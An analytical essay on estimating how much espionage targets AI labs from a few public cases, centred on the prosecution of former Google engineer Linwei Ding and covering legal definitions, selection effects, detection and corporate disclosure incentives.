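# Estimating the extent of espionage against AI labs from a handful of public prosecutions

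## The question and the kinds of evidence

Espionage against AI labs means secretly taking confidential material from companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. The most prized targets are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. A thief might want their source code, chip designs, research ideas or model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The public learns of such thefts mainly from a very small number of criminal cases in American courts.

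The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department described the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, as the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. Seven months later, the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out those that depended on a link to the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). People make very confident claims despite this thin record. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China had orchestrated a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal Western secrets (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026).

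The small number of prosecutions could equally mean that theft is rare. If it were pervasive, one might expect more than a handful of defendants, and some critics of past China investigations think the authorities found spies because they went looking for them. In Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, the lawyer for Hu, a scientist whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding NASA in a case unrelated to AI, said the FBI had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". Nobody has a full list of thefts to check either view against, so any estimate has to extrapolate from the public cases, and it is hard to decide how far.

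The extent of espionage affects how much labs should spend on security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, sets out five levels of protection for a lab's research ideas. The two lowest impose little burden. The two highest, for attackers on the scale of a leading intelligence service, involve isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The strongest attackers on the RAND scale could put about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into a single operation. Whether a lab should accept the disruption of the top two levels depends partly on how often such attackers try and how often they succeed, and the RAND team leave that judgment to others.

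Vetting also affects some groups more than others. At the June hearing, John Yang, who leads the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and other critics warned against broad measures aimed at students and researchers of Chinese descent. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials asked the House Intelligence Committee in July for more resources to protect AI companies. The White House has directed national security agencies to help safeguard American AI, but it has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

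### Four questions that people run together

"How much espionage is there?" can mean at least four things: how often somebody targets a lab, how often somebody takes something, how often a state directs the taking, and how much harm results. Someone who estimates one of these correctly can still be badly wrong about another.

Most of the testimony to Congress is about targeting. Frank Cilluffo, who runs a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, told the July hearing that anyone in China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". That is easy to believe, since the companies hold things that are expensive to develop and easy to copy. But evidence of targeting doesn't show how many thefts have occurred, because a lab could be targeted every day and lose nothing, or lose everything in one afternoon.

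Prosecutions are mainly evidence of how often people steal secrets, and they measure even that imperfectly, because American law punishes attempts and conspiracies as well as completed thefts. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the information was not a secret, as long as they believed it was. Anyone counting cases should therefore check that someone actually took something.

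State-directed theft is theft that a government ordered, paid for or ran. An engineer who copies files to start a company in Shanghai may help China's government without any official knowing of the plan.

Prosecutors need not prove that the owner lost anything. A court can convict on intended benefit and expected injury alone, so ten convictions could reflect severe harm to the country, or no harm at all if nobody ever opened the stolen folders.

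### What a thief can take, and by what route

The harm depends heavily on what the thief took. A recipient with enough computers can use stolen model weights immediately, running or adapting the model without repeating the research that produced it. Documents, code and chip designs take more work to use, because the recipient needs engineers who can build from them.

Research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They note that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Someone who steals such an idea can apply it to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model by using people's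 judgments of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have made any language model it trained much more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and skilled staff to build a working model. The value of the same theft can therefore range from almost nothing to a fortune, depending on who receives it.

Another possible target is model outputs, the answers a model gives to its users. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, here without the other developer's permission. Whether to include it in a count of thefts is a major choice. In September 2026 three US agencies named six China-based firms in distillation campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) presented the allegation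 as trade secret theft. But labs sell these outputs to customers, so they are an unusual kind of secret. An author should state whether an estimate includes distillation, because that changes what the estimate measures.

The routes fall into four broad groups:

- An insider copies files, carries knowledge to a new employer, or talks too freely. Outsiders can recruit insiders through bribery, extortion or seduction, or place their own candidate in a job.
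- An intruder breaks into the network, for instance with an employee's password or through a software flaw that nobody has yet fixed.
- A supplier with access to the lab's information or equipment becomes the way in. So can outside code that the lab builds into its own software.
- An ordinary customer queries the model through its public service and collects the answers.

Operations often combine these routes, as when an intruder uses a password that an insider sold. The RAND report divides the routes into 44 methods of attack, and the experts at its workshop worried most about human intelligence (recruiting people, placing them or getting them to talk). Only 20 experts took part, and they rated how feasible each method is, so their ratings help in deciding where to look for thefts but don't measure how often each method is used.

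How a secret is taken and what kind of material it is also affect whether anyone notices. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing, though the copying may leave a record on a server. An idea can be passed on in a phone call without leaving even that. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in the Justice Department's view, memorizing a secret can count as taking it. But the department also values physical evidence of copying, because without it a defendant can claim to have had the same idea independently. For that reason alone, public cases will tend to involve files.

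### Two crimes and the element that separates them

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two crimes that matter here. Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) is taking valuable confidential business information, whether or not a foreign state is involved. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. For both crimes, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, and that has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

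| Element | Trade secret theft (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving the secret without authorization | The same |
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, its agent or a body it controls, in any way |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew it would follow | No such element |
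| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such element |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

The two crimes differ in several ways on paper, but most of the differences hardly matter in a case about an AI lab, since the lab sells its products across borders and a thief will usually know that the lab stands to lose. In practice, the foreign government element separates the two charges. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a foreign company satisfies this element only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it.

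Economic espionage charges are not a count of state-directed thefts. In April 2025 Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, held that the statute does not require foreign government sponsorship or coordination, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. On that reading, a man who steals chip designs on his own initiative, knowing that a state-owned firm will profit from them, commits economic espionage. There is some legal support for a narrower reading. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, carries a comment recommending its use where there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity".

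A plain theft charge can also mislead, because it does not rule out a foreign government's involvement. Section 1832 covers commercial theft "regardless of who benefits", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1122. Introduction to the Economic Espionage Act*. A prosecutor who suspects a foreign intelligence service but cannot prove the connection can still charge the theft under this section.

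### From cases to thefts

Suppose police arrest four shoplifters at a department store in one year, and the owner wants to know how many thefts there were. The numerator is the number of arrests, four. The owner doesn't know the denominator, which is the number of all thefts, whether or not anyone was caught. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the chance that a theft ends in an arrest.

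The owner can estimate the number of thefts from the number of arrests by testing the guards. Suppose the store hires actors to steal things and counts how many the guards catch. If they catch one actor in ten, four arrests suggest about 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 thefts, and if they catch one in fifty, about 200.

For AI labs the matching quantity is the charging probability, written *p*: the chance that a given theft has led to a public criminal charge by the date of the count. With *C* for the number of thefts that led to charges and *N* for the number of all thefts, the estimate is

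*N* ≈ *C* ÷ *p*

Charges can come long after a theft. Nearly two years passed between Ding's first uploads and the indictment, so last winter's thefts may not appear in court until next year or later. A lab can pay people to test its alarms, but nobody can stage real thefts to measure *p*, the share of thefts that lead to charges. The value of *p* therefore has to come from argument, and if two estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, so will the resulting estimates of the number of thefts.

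The second difficulty, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that the guards mostly catch nervous teenagers. They rarely catch professionals, and they never search the night manager. An owner who studied only the arrests would conclude that shoplifters are nervous teenagers. This is a selection effect, which arises when the cases we see differ systematically from those we do not. It can mislead the owner about the number of thefts as well as about who commits them. Four arrests are consistent with 40 amateur thefts of which the guards catch a tenth, but they are equally consistent with 40 amateur thefts plus 1,000 by professionals whom the guards never catch. The formula still holds in the second case, with *p* at 4 in 1,040. But if the actors all behaved like amateurs, the owner would still believe *p* was one in ten.

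Prosecutions for AI theft may overrepresent clumsy thieves. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Judge Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and investigators presumably catch people like that more often than trained agents. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that, before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought this one had it involved a different country. That is one judge's hunch, but if it is right, China's share of the prosecutions overstates its share of the thefts. Prosecutors also sometimes charge innocent people, so the count of known cases can be too high even if the true number of thefts is far above it.

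### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on the number of thefts:

- Court records show in detail what one person took and how, though an indictment is only an accusation until a jury or a guilty plea confirms it.
- Company statements can reveal incidents that no prosecutor took up, but each company chooses what to disclose and outsiders can seldom check it.
- Government totals, such as the FBI's figures for investigations related to China, show how much work officials are doing, across many industries besides AI.
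- Unnamed or classified sources may know of thefts that nobody has announced, while readers have little means of telling firsthand knowledge from rumor.

The four kinds of evidence overlap. A lab that finds a theft may publish a statement and call the FBI, which opens an investigation. A former official may then mention the matter to a reporter, and an indictment may follow a year later. Adding up the sources would count that one theft four or five times.

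## Compiling the public cases

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to give each theft one row and put every indictment, lawsuit, press release and sanctions notice about it in that row. For example, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google and became an executive at Uber, gets one row even though he faced 33 counts of trade secret theft over Google's self-driving car program. He pleaded guilty to one count, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

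### Deciding what goes in

It is best to set the criteria for including a case before looking at the cases, because the total is so small that one convenient exception can double it.

The list depends most on which employers it covers. The best-documented thief worked on Google's data centers, not in Google DeepMind, which trains the company's leading models. A list restricted to DeepMind would leave him out and might well be empty. That seems too narrow, since Google trains its models on the systems he copied, and anyone setting up a rival lab would want them. Companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia, are one step further away, and whoever compiles the list has to say whether they count.

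News stories often mix the theft of secrets with smuggling. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions an Nvidia employee whom Taiwanese prosecutors detained in a chip-smuggling investigation, and charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Both cases are about where hardware went, not stolen secrets, so they don't belong on the list under any sensible rule.

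It is less clear whether to count civil suits. A prosecutor needs a grand jury's approval to bring charges like these and then has to persuade a trial jury beyond reasonable doubt. A company can sue on much weaker evidence, perhaps partly to scare other employees or slow down a competitor. But leaving lawsuits out would miss alleged thefts that prosecutors never took up. Anyone who adds lawsuits to *C* in the formula *C* ÷ *p* also needs a higher *p*, because the current *p* covers only criminal charges.

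A list also needs a period, a country and a standard of proof. American cases since about 2019 are the easiest to find, but other countries prosecute too. Taiwan, for example, brought charges in 2025 over the chipmaking secrets of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The safest way to handle proof is to record each case's status with a date, because the status can change twice in a year, as it did in Linwei Ding's case.

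### What Ding took, and how Google found out

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. He copied material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those. Google monitored and logged certain transfers from its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. A jury later convicted him of the thefts, although it did not have to agree with every detail in the indictment.

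The files covered the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems built from another company's graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories of trade secret, none of which consists of model weights. A recipient would have learned a great deal about building the machines that train a large model, but would still have had to train the model itself.

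About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, sent Ding emails showing that it had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that funds startups, later took a seven percent stake. Ding did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan. In November he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that advertised experience with Google's platform and said the company need only "replicate and upgrade it".

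Google noticed nothing until December 2, 2023, when Ding, then in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. When an investigator questioned him six days later, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the thousand or so files in the first account, and Google had not found them when he resigned on December 26.

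Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It was only then that Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and discovered the earlier uploads. Investigators also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the building's entrance on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

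Google discovered the main theft 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last. It had the logs throughout that time but no reason to search them. If Ding had stopped in May 2023 and stayed away from investor conferences, Google might never have looked.

### From four counts to fourteen

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The February 2025 indictment replaced these with 14 counts, charging each of the seven categories of trade secrets twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage. Both indictments were based on the same series of uploads, so the increase in counts is not evidence of additional theft.

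The new claim was that Ding meant to benefit China's government. As evidence, prosecutors cited a November 2023 presentation in which he quoted national AI policies, a December company memo about selling services to state bodies, and his application that month to a government talent program that rewards people for bringing expertise to China. At trial, they added that he had intended to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

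In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage charges go to trial, but called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported. At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that the files weren't trade secrets and that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

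### Why the espionage counts fell

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to overturn the verdict. On June 29 Chhabria refused him an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved the intended benefit to China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit that government, Reuters reported. He acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and left the seven theft counts in place.

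The problem was mostly that Ding's uploads ended in the spring of 2023, while the evidence about Chinese state bodies came from the autumn and winter. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a June 2026 hearing at which Chhabria pressed prosecutors on this gap. He called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

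Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with the Chinese state from the first upload in May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. He was courting state bodies by then, and prosecutors called the download part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a separate theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

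Those were remarks at a hearing, not the ruling itself, but later accounts of the ruling fit them. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) says the proof failed for the "relevant period". Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the ruling shows timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. It is hard to portray a man as planning from the start to help a government when he muddled along from one company to the next.

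The acquittal is limited evidence for either side. The judge found that prosecutors had failed to connect the theft to any wish Ding had to work with the Chinese state, but did not rule out that he had such a wish. But prosecutors fell short even though they did not have to prove that Beijing had ordered the theft.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

The defense asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution.

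News reports give different figures for the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put it at $2,500, while Business Today printed $25,000, presumably because one of them misplaced a zero. I slightly prefer Miller's figure because it comes from a specialist legal news service and is attributed to the judge. Only the written judgment would settle the matter, but the amount doesn't affect any estimate of espionage.

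Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A government win would return the number of standing convictions for AI-related economic espionage in this case from zero to one, while a win for Ding could overturn even the theft convictions. Even without any new thefts, a list of convictions compiled in July 2026 would already differ from one compiled in September.

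On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them: Zhisuan, the firm behind MiraclePlus, two of its investment funds, and a company that one of the funds owns. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and MiraclePlus of supporting it. It sanctioned the other three only because of who owns or controls them. All five sanctions relate to one theft that was already on the list, so they don't add a new case.

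The sanctions do not revive the claim about China's government either. They rest on a decision by officials rather than a trial, and the department said that Ding had stolen for his own benefit and that of Chinese technology companies, a more modest claim than the FBI's in January. The department limited its accusation to theft on or after January 5, 2023, when the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) became law, which excludes more than seven months of Ding's uploads. The government had first used the act only that February, against a Russian broker of stolen secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions egregious and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing.

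### How many files?

Published figures for the size of Ding's theft range from hundreds of documents to 14,000 pages. Most of them can be reconciled.

The first public count of the files Ding uploaded was more than 500, and the 2025 indictment raised it to more than 1,000. Courthouse News gives the most exact count, 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, which it attributes to the government. That fits the indictment and averages about 11 pages per document. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict refers to "more than two thousand pages" containing Google's AI trade secrets. Most likely, the 14,000 pages are everything Ding uploaded and the 2,000 are the part that prosecutors presented as trade secrets.

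The Hacker News (2026) then reported the 2,000 pages as over 2,000 documents, apparently by mistake, which makes the theft sound about 60 percent larger than the government's total of 1,255 documents. Bloomberg Government's "hundreds" is too low if it means everything he took, though it may refer only to the trade secrets. A compiler should copy the unit along with the number, and check the court record where the two don't fit.

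### The other cases

The remaining cases are thinner, and most of them are still only accusations.

**Google and Iran.** In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers, including former Google employees, with stealing trade secrets about processor security from Google and other companies. The prosecutors alleged that some of the material went to Iran. The charges were trade secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, none of which requires proof that Iran's government would benefit. The secrets had more to do with mobile processors than with training AI models.

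**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026. The alleged beneficiary is an American competitor, not a foreign government. The second suit repeats the accusations against Li, so a tally of lawsuits would count them twice.

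**Meta.** In 2024 Meta sued a former vice president in a California state court, alleging that he had taken internal documents about its data centers and staff to a startup that sells AI computing. The case is civil, and Meta did not allege that any government was involved.

**Nvidia.** The French car-parts maker Valeo sued Nvidia in 2023, alleging that an engineer had brought Valeo's source code for parking software with him when he moved to Nvidia. Because Nvidia is the alleged recipient, the case does not belong on a list of thefts from AI chip designers.

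**Google's self-driving cars.** Levandowski received 18 months in prison in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Like Ding, he was a Google engineer who took files and went into business elsewhere. The same US Attorney's office charged both men, though no foreign country was involved in Levandowski's case, which is some evidence against Chhabria's suspicion that prosecutors would have ignored Ding if another country had been involved. The evidence is limited, however, because this is only one case and a judge in a related civil suit had referred it to prosecutors.

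Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is the victim in any of these cases. That could mean nobody has stolen from them, they haven't noticed a theft, or they dealt with one privately. The list may well be missing cases, because some indictments remain under seal, some disputes go to private arbitration, and court records don't label cases that involve AI.

### The count under three rules

| Rule | What goes in | Cases | Charged as benefiting a foreign government | Such a charge upheld |
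|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Standing US convictions for taking secrets used to train or run large AI models from a company that develops them | 1: Ding | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | US criminal charges since 2023, proved or not, for taking technical secrets from such a company or an AI chip designer | 2: adds Google and Iran | 1 | 0 |
| Loose | Civil suits as well, and cases since 2019 about other AI technology | 5: adds xAI, Meta and Levandowski | 1 | 0 |

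The table treats xAI's two suits as one case. It counts cases as they stood after the August ruling, when both appeals in the Ding case were undecided.

The total varies fivefold depending on the rule, which authors often don't state, but the last column stays the same. The loose list gives no more support than the strict one to the claim that foreign governments are behind the thefts, because the extra cases are mostly about engineers changing jobs. Anyone who quotes the loose total of five in a discussion of Chinese espionage is including four cases that have nothing to do with China.

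The middle rule is the most natural starting point for the formula, because *C* is meant to be the number of thefts that led to criminal charges. Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts therefore does not reduce *C*. The Google and Iran case belongs in *C* only provisionally, since the charges might fail, and only if secrets about phone processors count as AI secrets. So *C* is one or two, and the final estimate is twice as large if it is two.

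### A larger list and its rules

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, publishes a much longer list, a survey of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000. The 2023 version contains 224 reported incidents. That total depends on the rules for inclusion just as heavily as a list of five does, though people sometimes cite it as a measure of how much espionage there is.

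The CSIS survey includes publicly reported incidents, whether or not they led to a conviction. Hacking therefore makes up close to half of them, even though the hackers seldom appear in an American court. The survey covers every kind of target, from weapons designs to politicians, and a little over half of the incidents involve commercial technology. It leaves out spying on American companies inside China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property.

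Excluding the lawsuits is defensible, because many are ordinary commercial disputes, but it greatly reduces the count. CSIS reports 224 cases, while a compiler who included the lawsuits would report over 1,400 from the same public record.

The survey is more useful for AI labs as a source of leads than as a total count. Its rules would exclude the xAI, Meta, Levandowski and Iran cases, none of which involves China, and its 2023 version predates Ding's indictment. Because it covers only Chinese incidents, it also can't be used to estimate China's share of all thefts. That would require an equally thorough search for thefts on behalf of Russia, Iran, allied countries and rival companies.

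## What AI companies detect and report

A theft can appear on lists like these only if somebody notices it and reports it to a court, the police or the public. Many of the missing thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported, and so never reached a prosecutor. Nobody has measured how often that happens at AI labs. The evidence comes from other kinds of companies, and it is better for identifying which thefts go unrecorded than for estimating how many.

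### What leaves a trace

Bulk copying is the easiest kind of theft to reconstruct, because company networks record who downloaded or uploaded what. In Bitkom's survey of German companies, *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), 68 percent of the victims who had learned something about their attackers had learned it from log files, and only 6 percent from a tip or a confession. But logs reveal a theft only once someone reads them, and Google took a long time to find Linwei Ding's uploads.

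Public events can also alert a company to a theft. The thief may appear at a conference as the founder of a new company, or his new employer may release a suspiciously similar product. Such similarity is weak evidence in AI, where labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and often reach the same idea within months.

An idea that an employee remembers leaves no record in a company's logs, and a photograph of a screen leaves almost none. If an engineer photographs a document on her screen, the log shows only that she opened a file she was allowed to open, as employees do all day. An intruder who logs in with a stolen but valid password looks much the same. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes intruders who keep their access for more than a year by favoring real credentials over custom malware, so that their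 activity resembles routine administration.

Bitkom's figures suggest that companies are more likely to be certain about digital theft than about eavesdropping. Thirty percent of the companies were sure that somebody had stolen business data from them digitally in the past year, and 15 percent suspected it. Only 7 percent were sure that somebody had eavesdropped on meetings or calls at their premises, while 26 percent suspected it. Some of those suspicions are surely wrong, but a company has few ways to find out which.

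### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. In the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got hired as remote IT workers. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, averaged 393 days. Companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so in a typical BRICKSTORM case the records of the break-in had been gone for ten months before anyone looked for them.

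Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the investigations, heard from an outsider in 34 percent, and heard from the attacker in 14 percent. An estimate for espionage should exclude the ransomware cases, because spies don't demand ransoms. In those cases, victims heard from the attacker 44 percent of the time and from an outsider 15 percent of the time. If only ransomware attackers notified their victims, ransomware accounted for about a third of the investigations (14 ÷ 44), and outsiders alerted the victim in about 43 percent of the rest. The 43 percent figure is probably a little high, because some thieves demand money without using ransomware.

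The sample is large but not well suited to this purpose. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of work across more than 16 industries, with high tech the largest at 17 percent. Mandiant doesn't separate out AI labs, and its cases presumably include few ordinary employees who leave with a folder of documents. More importantly, every case is an intrusion that somebody discovered, so the 122-day median leaves out any spy who broke in, copied a model and left unnoticed.

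Companies seem to know that they are bad at detecting security incidents. Among German firms damaged by a cyberattack, 59 percent blamed poor detection, the most commonly cited cause.

### Why careless thieves fill the record

Four of the five cases on the loose list involve someone who left for another technology business or founded one. These people may well commit a large share of thefts, because they have both access to the files and an immediate use for them. But they are also unusually easy to catch. The old employer often knows where they went and has a commercial reason to check what they downloaded in their last weeks. The new business has to use the secrets in its products and investor pitches, which makes them hard to hide. Most of these people have also never stolen anything before, so they make mistakes.

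An employee who spies for an intelligence service has good reason to stay in the job, so there is no resignation to prompt a search. The service doesn't have to launch a product, and it wants to protect its source. State hackers often target routers and similar devices that cannot run standard security software. Kutscher notes that they can intercept passwords in the traffic passing through these devices without touching a workstation or server. Mandiant has seen skilled intruders wipe logs and disguise their changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to work out what they took.

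Skilled state operations are therefore probably under-represented in the public cases. Dwell times give some independent support for this, since espionage went undetected almost nine times as long as the typical intrusion. But the argument would be the same whether there were a thousand hidden operations or none, so it doesn't help estimate how many there are.

Counterintelligence agencies also look for state spies. Half of the German companies that learned something about their attackers got information from the authorities, up from 24 percent two years earlier. The FBI might tell an American lab about a foreign hacking group before the lab notices that one of its engineers has a startup on the side. But labs shouldn't count on such a warning. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher's testimony to a congressional commission, describes American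 AI developers as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

### Reasons to keep quiet, and reasons to speak

American law does not generally require a lab to call the police when it discovers that somebody has copied its files, and the lab has good reasons to keep quiet. News of a theft worries customers and investors. Based on the losses companies reported in Bitkom's survey, damaged reputations and bad press cost the German economy €21.1 billion in a year, a tenth of total losses, and legal disputes cost €34.9 billion.

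A trial also forces the lab to explain what the secret was and how the lab protected it. The defense will try to show that the protection was too poor for the files to count as trade secrets. If the thief is already abroad, the lab may go through the trial without recovering anything. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the company told its staff but not the public.

A stock market listing gives an AI company reasons both to hide a theft and to disclose it. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company named even the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. A company in that position won't be eager to announce a theft, but people buying its shares may sue if it hides a serious one.

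Companies disclose thefts when they want a court to stop a rival from using their files, or when they want help from the government. They can also gain from being seen as victims, because a theft suggests that their product was worth stealing and that a competitor owes its success to their work. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, it argued that their rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting exports of AI chips, a policy it already supported.

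Outsiders mostly hear about investigations that found something, because a company that investigated a rival's success and found nothing improper would have no reason to announce it. None of this makes Anthropic's figures wrong.

A lab's incentive to disclose a theft also depends on the kind of theft. Stolen weights would suggest that the lab cannot guard its most valuable possession. Admitting this could put government support at risk if Congress took Lohn's advice to first demand assurances that developers can protect their technology. A distillation campaign is much less embarrassing because nobody broke in. Labs are therefore probably more willing to announce distillation than stolen weights, which fits the public record so far.

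### What the law makes companies disclose

No general rule requires an AI lab to tell the public that somebody has stolen its secrets. Three sets of rules come closest:

| Rules | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | Everyone |
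| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Access to or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, and certain other grave incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials or, in an emergency, another suitable authority |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days | The EU's AI Office |

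The SEC's rule, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an incident broadly as an unauthorized occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality of the information there. An employee's secret downloads would seem to fit this definition, but an idea she leaves with in her memory would not.

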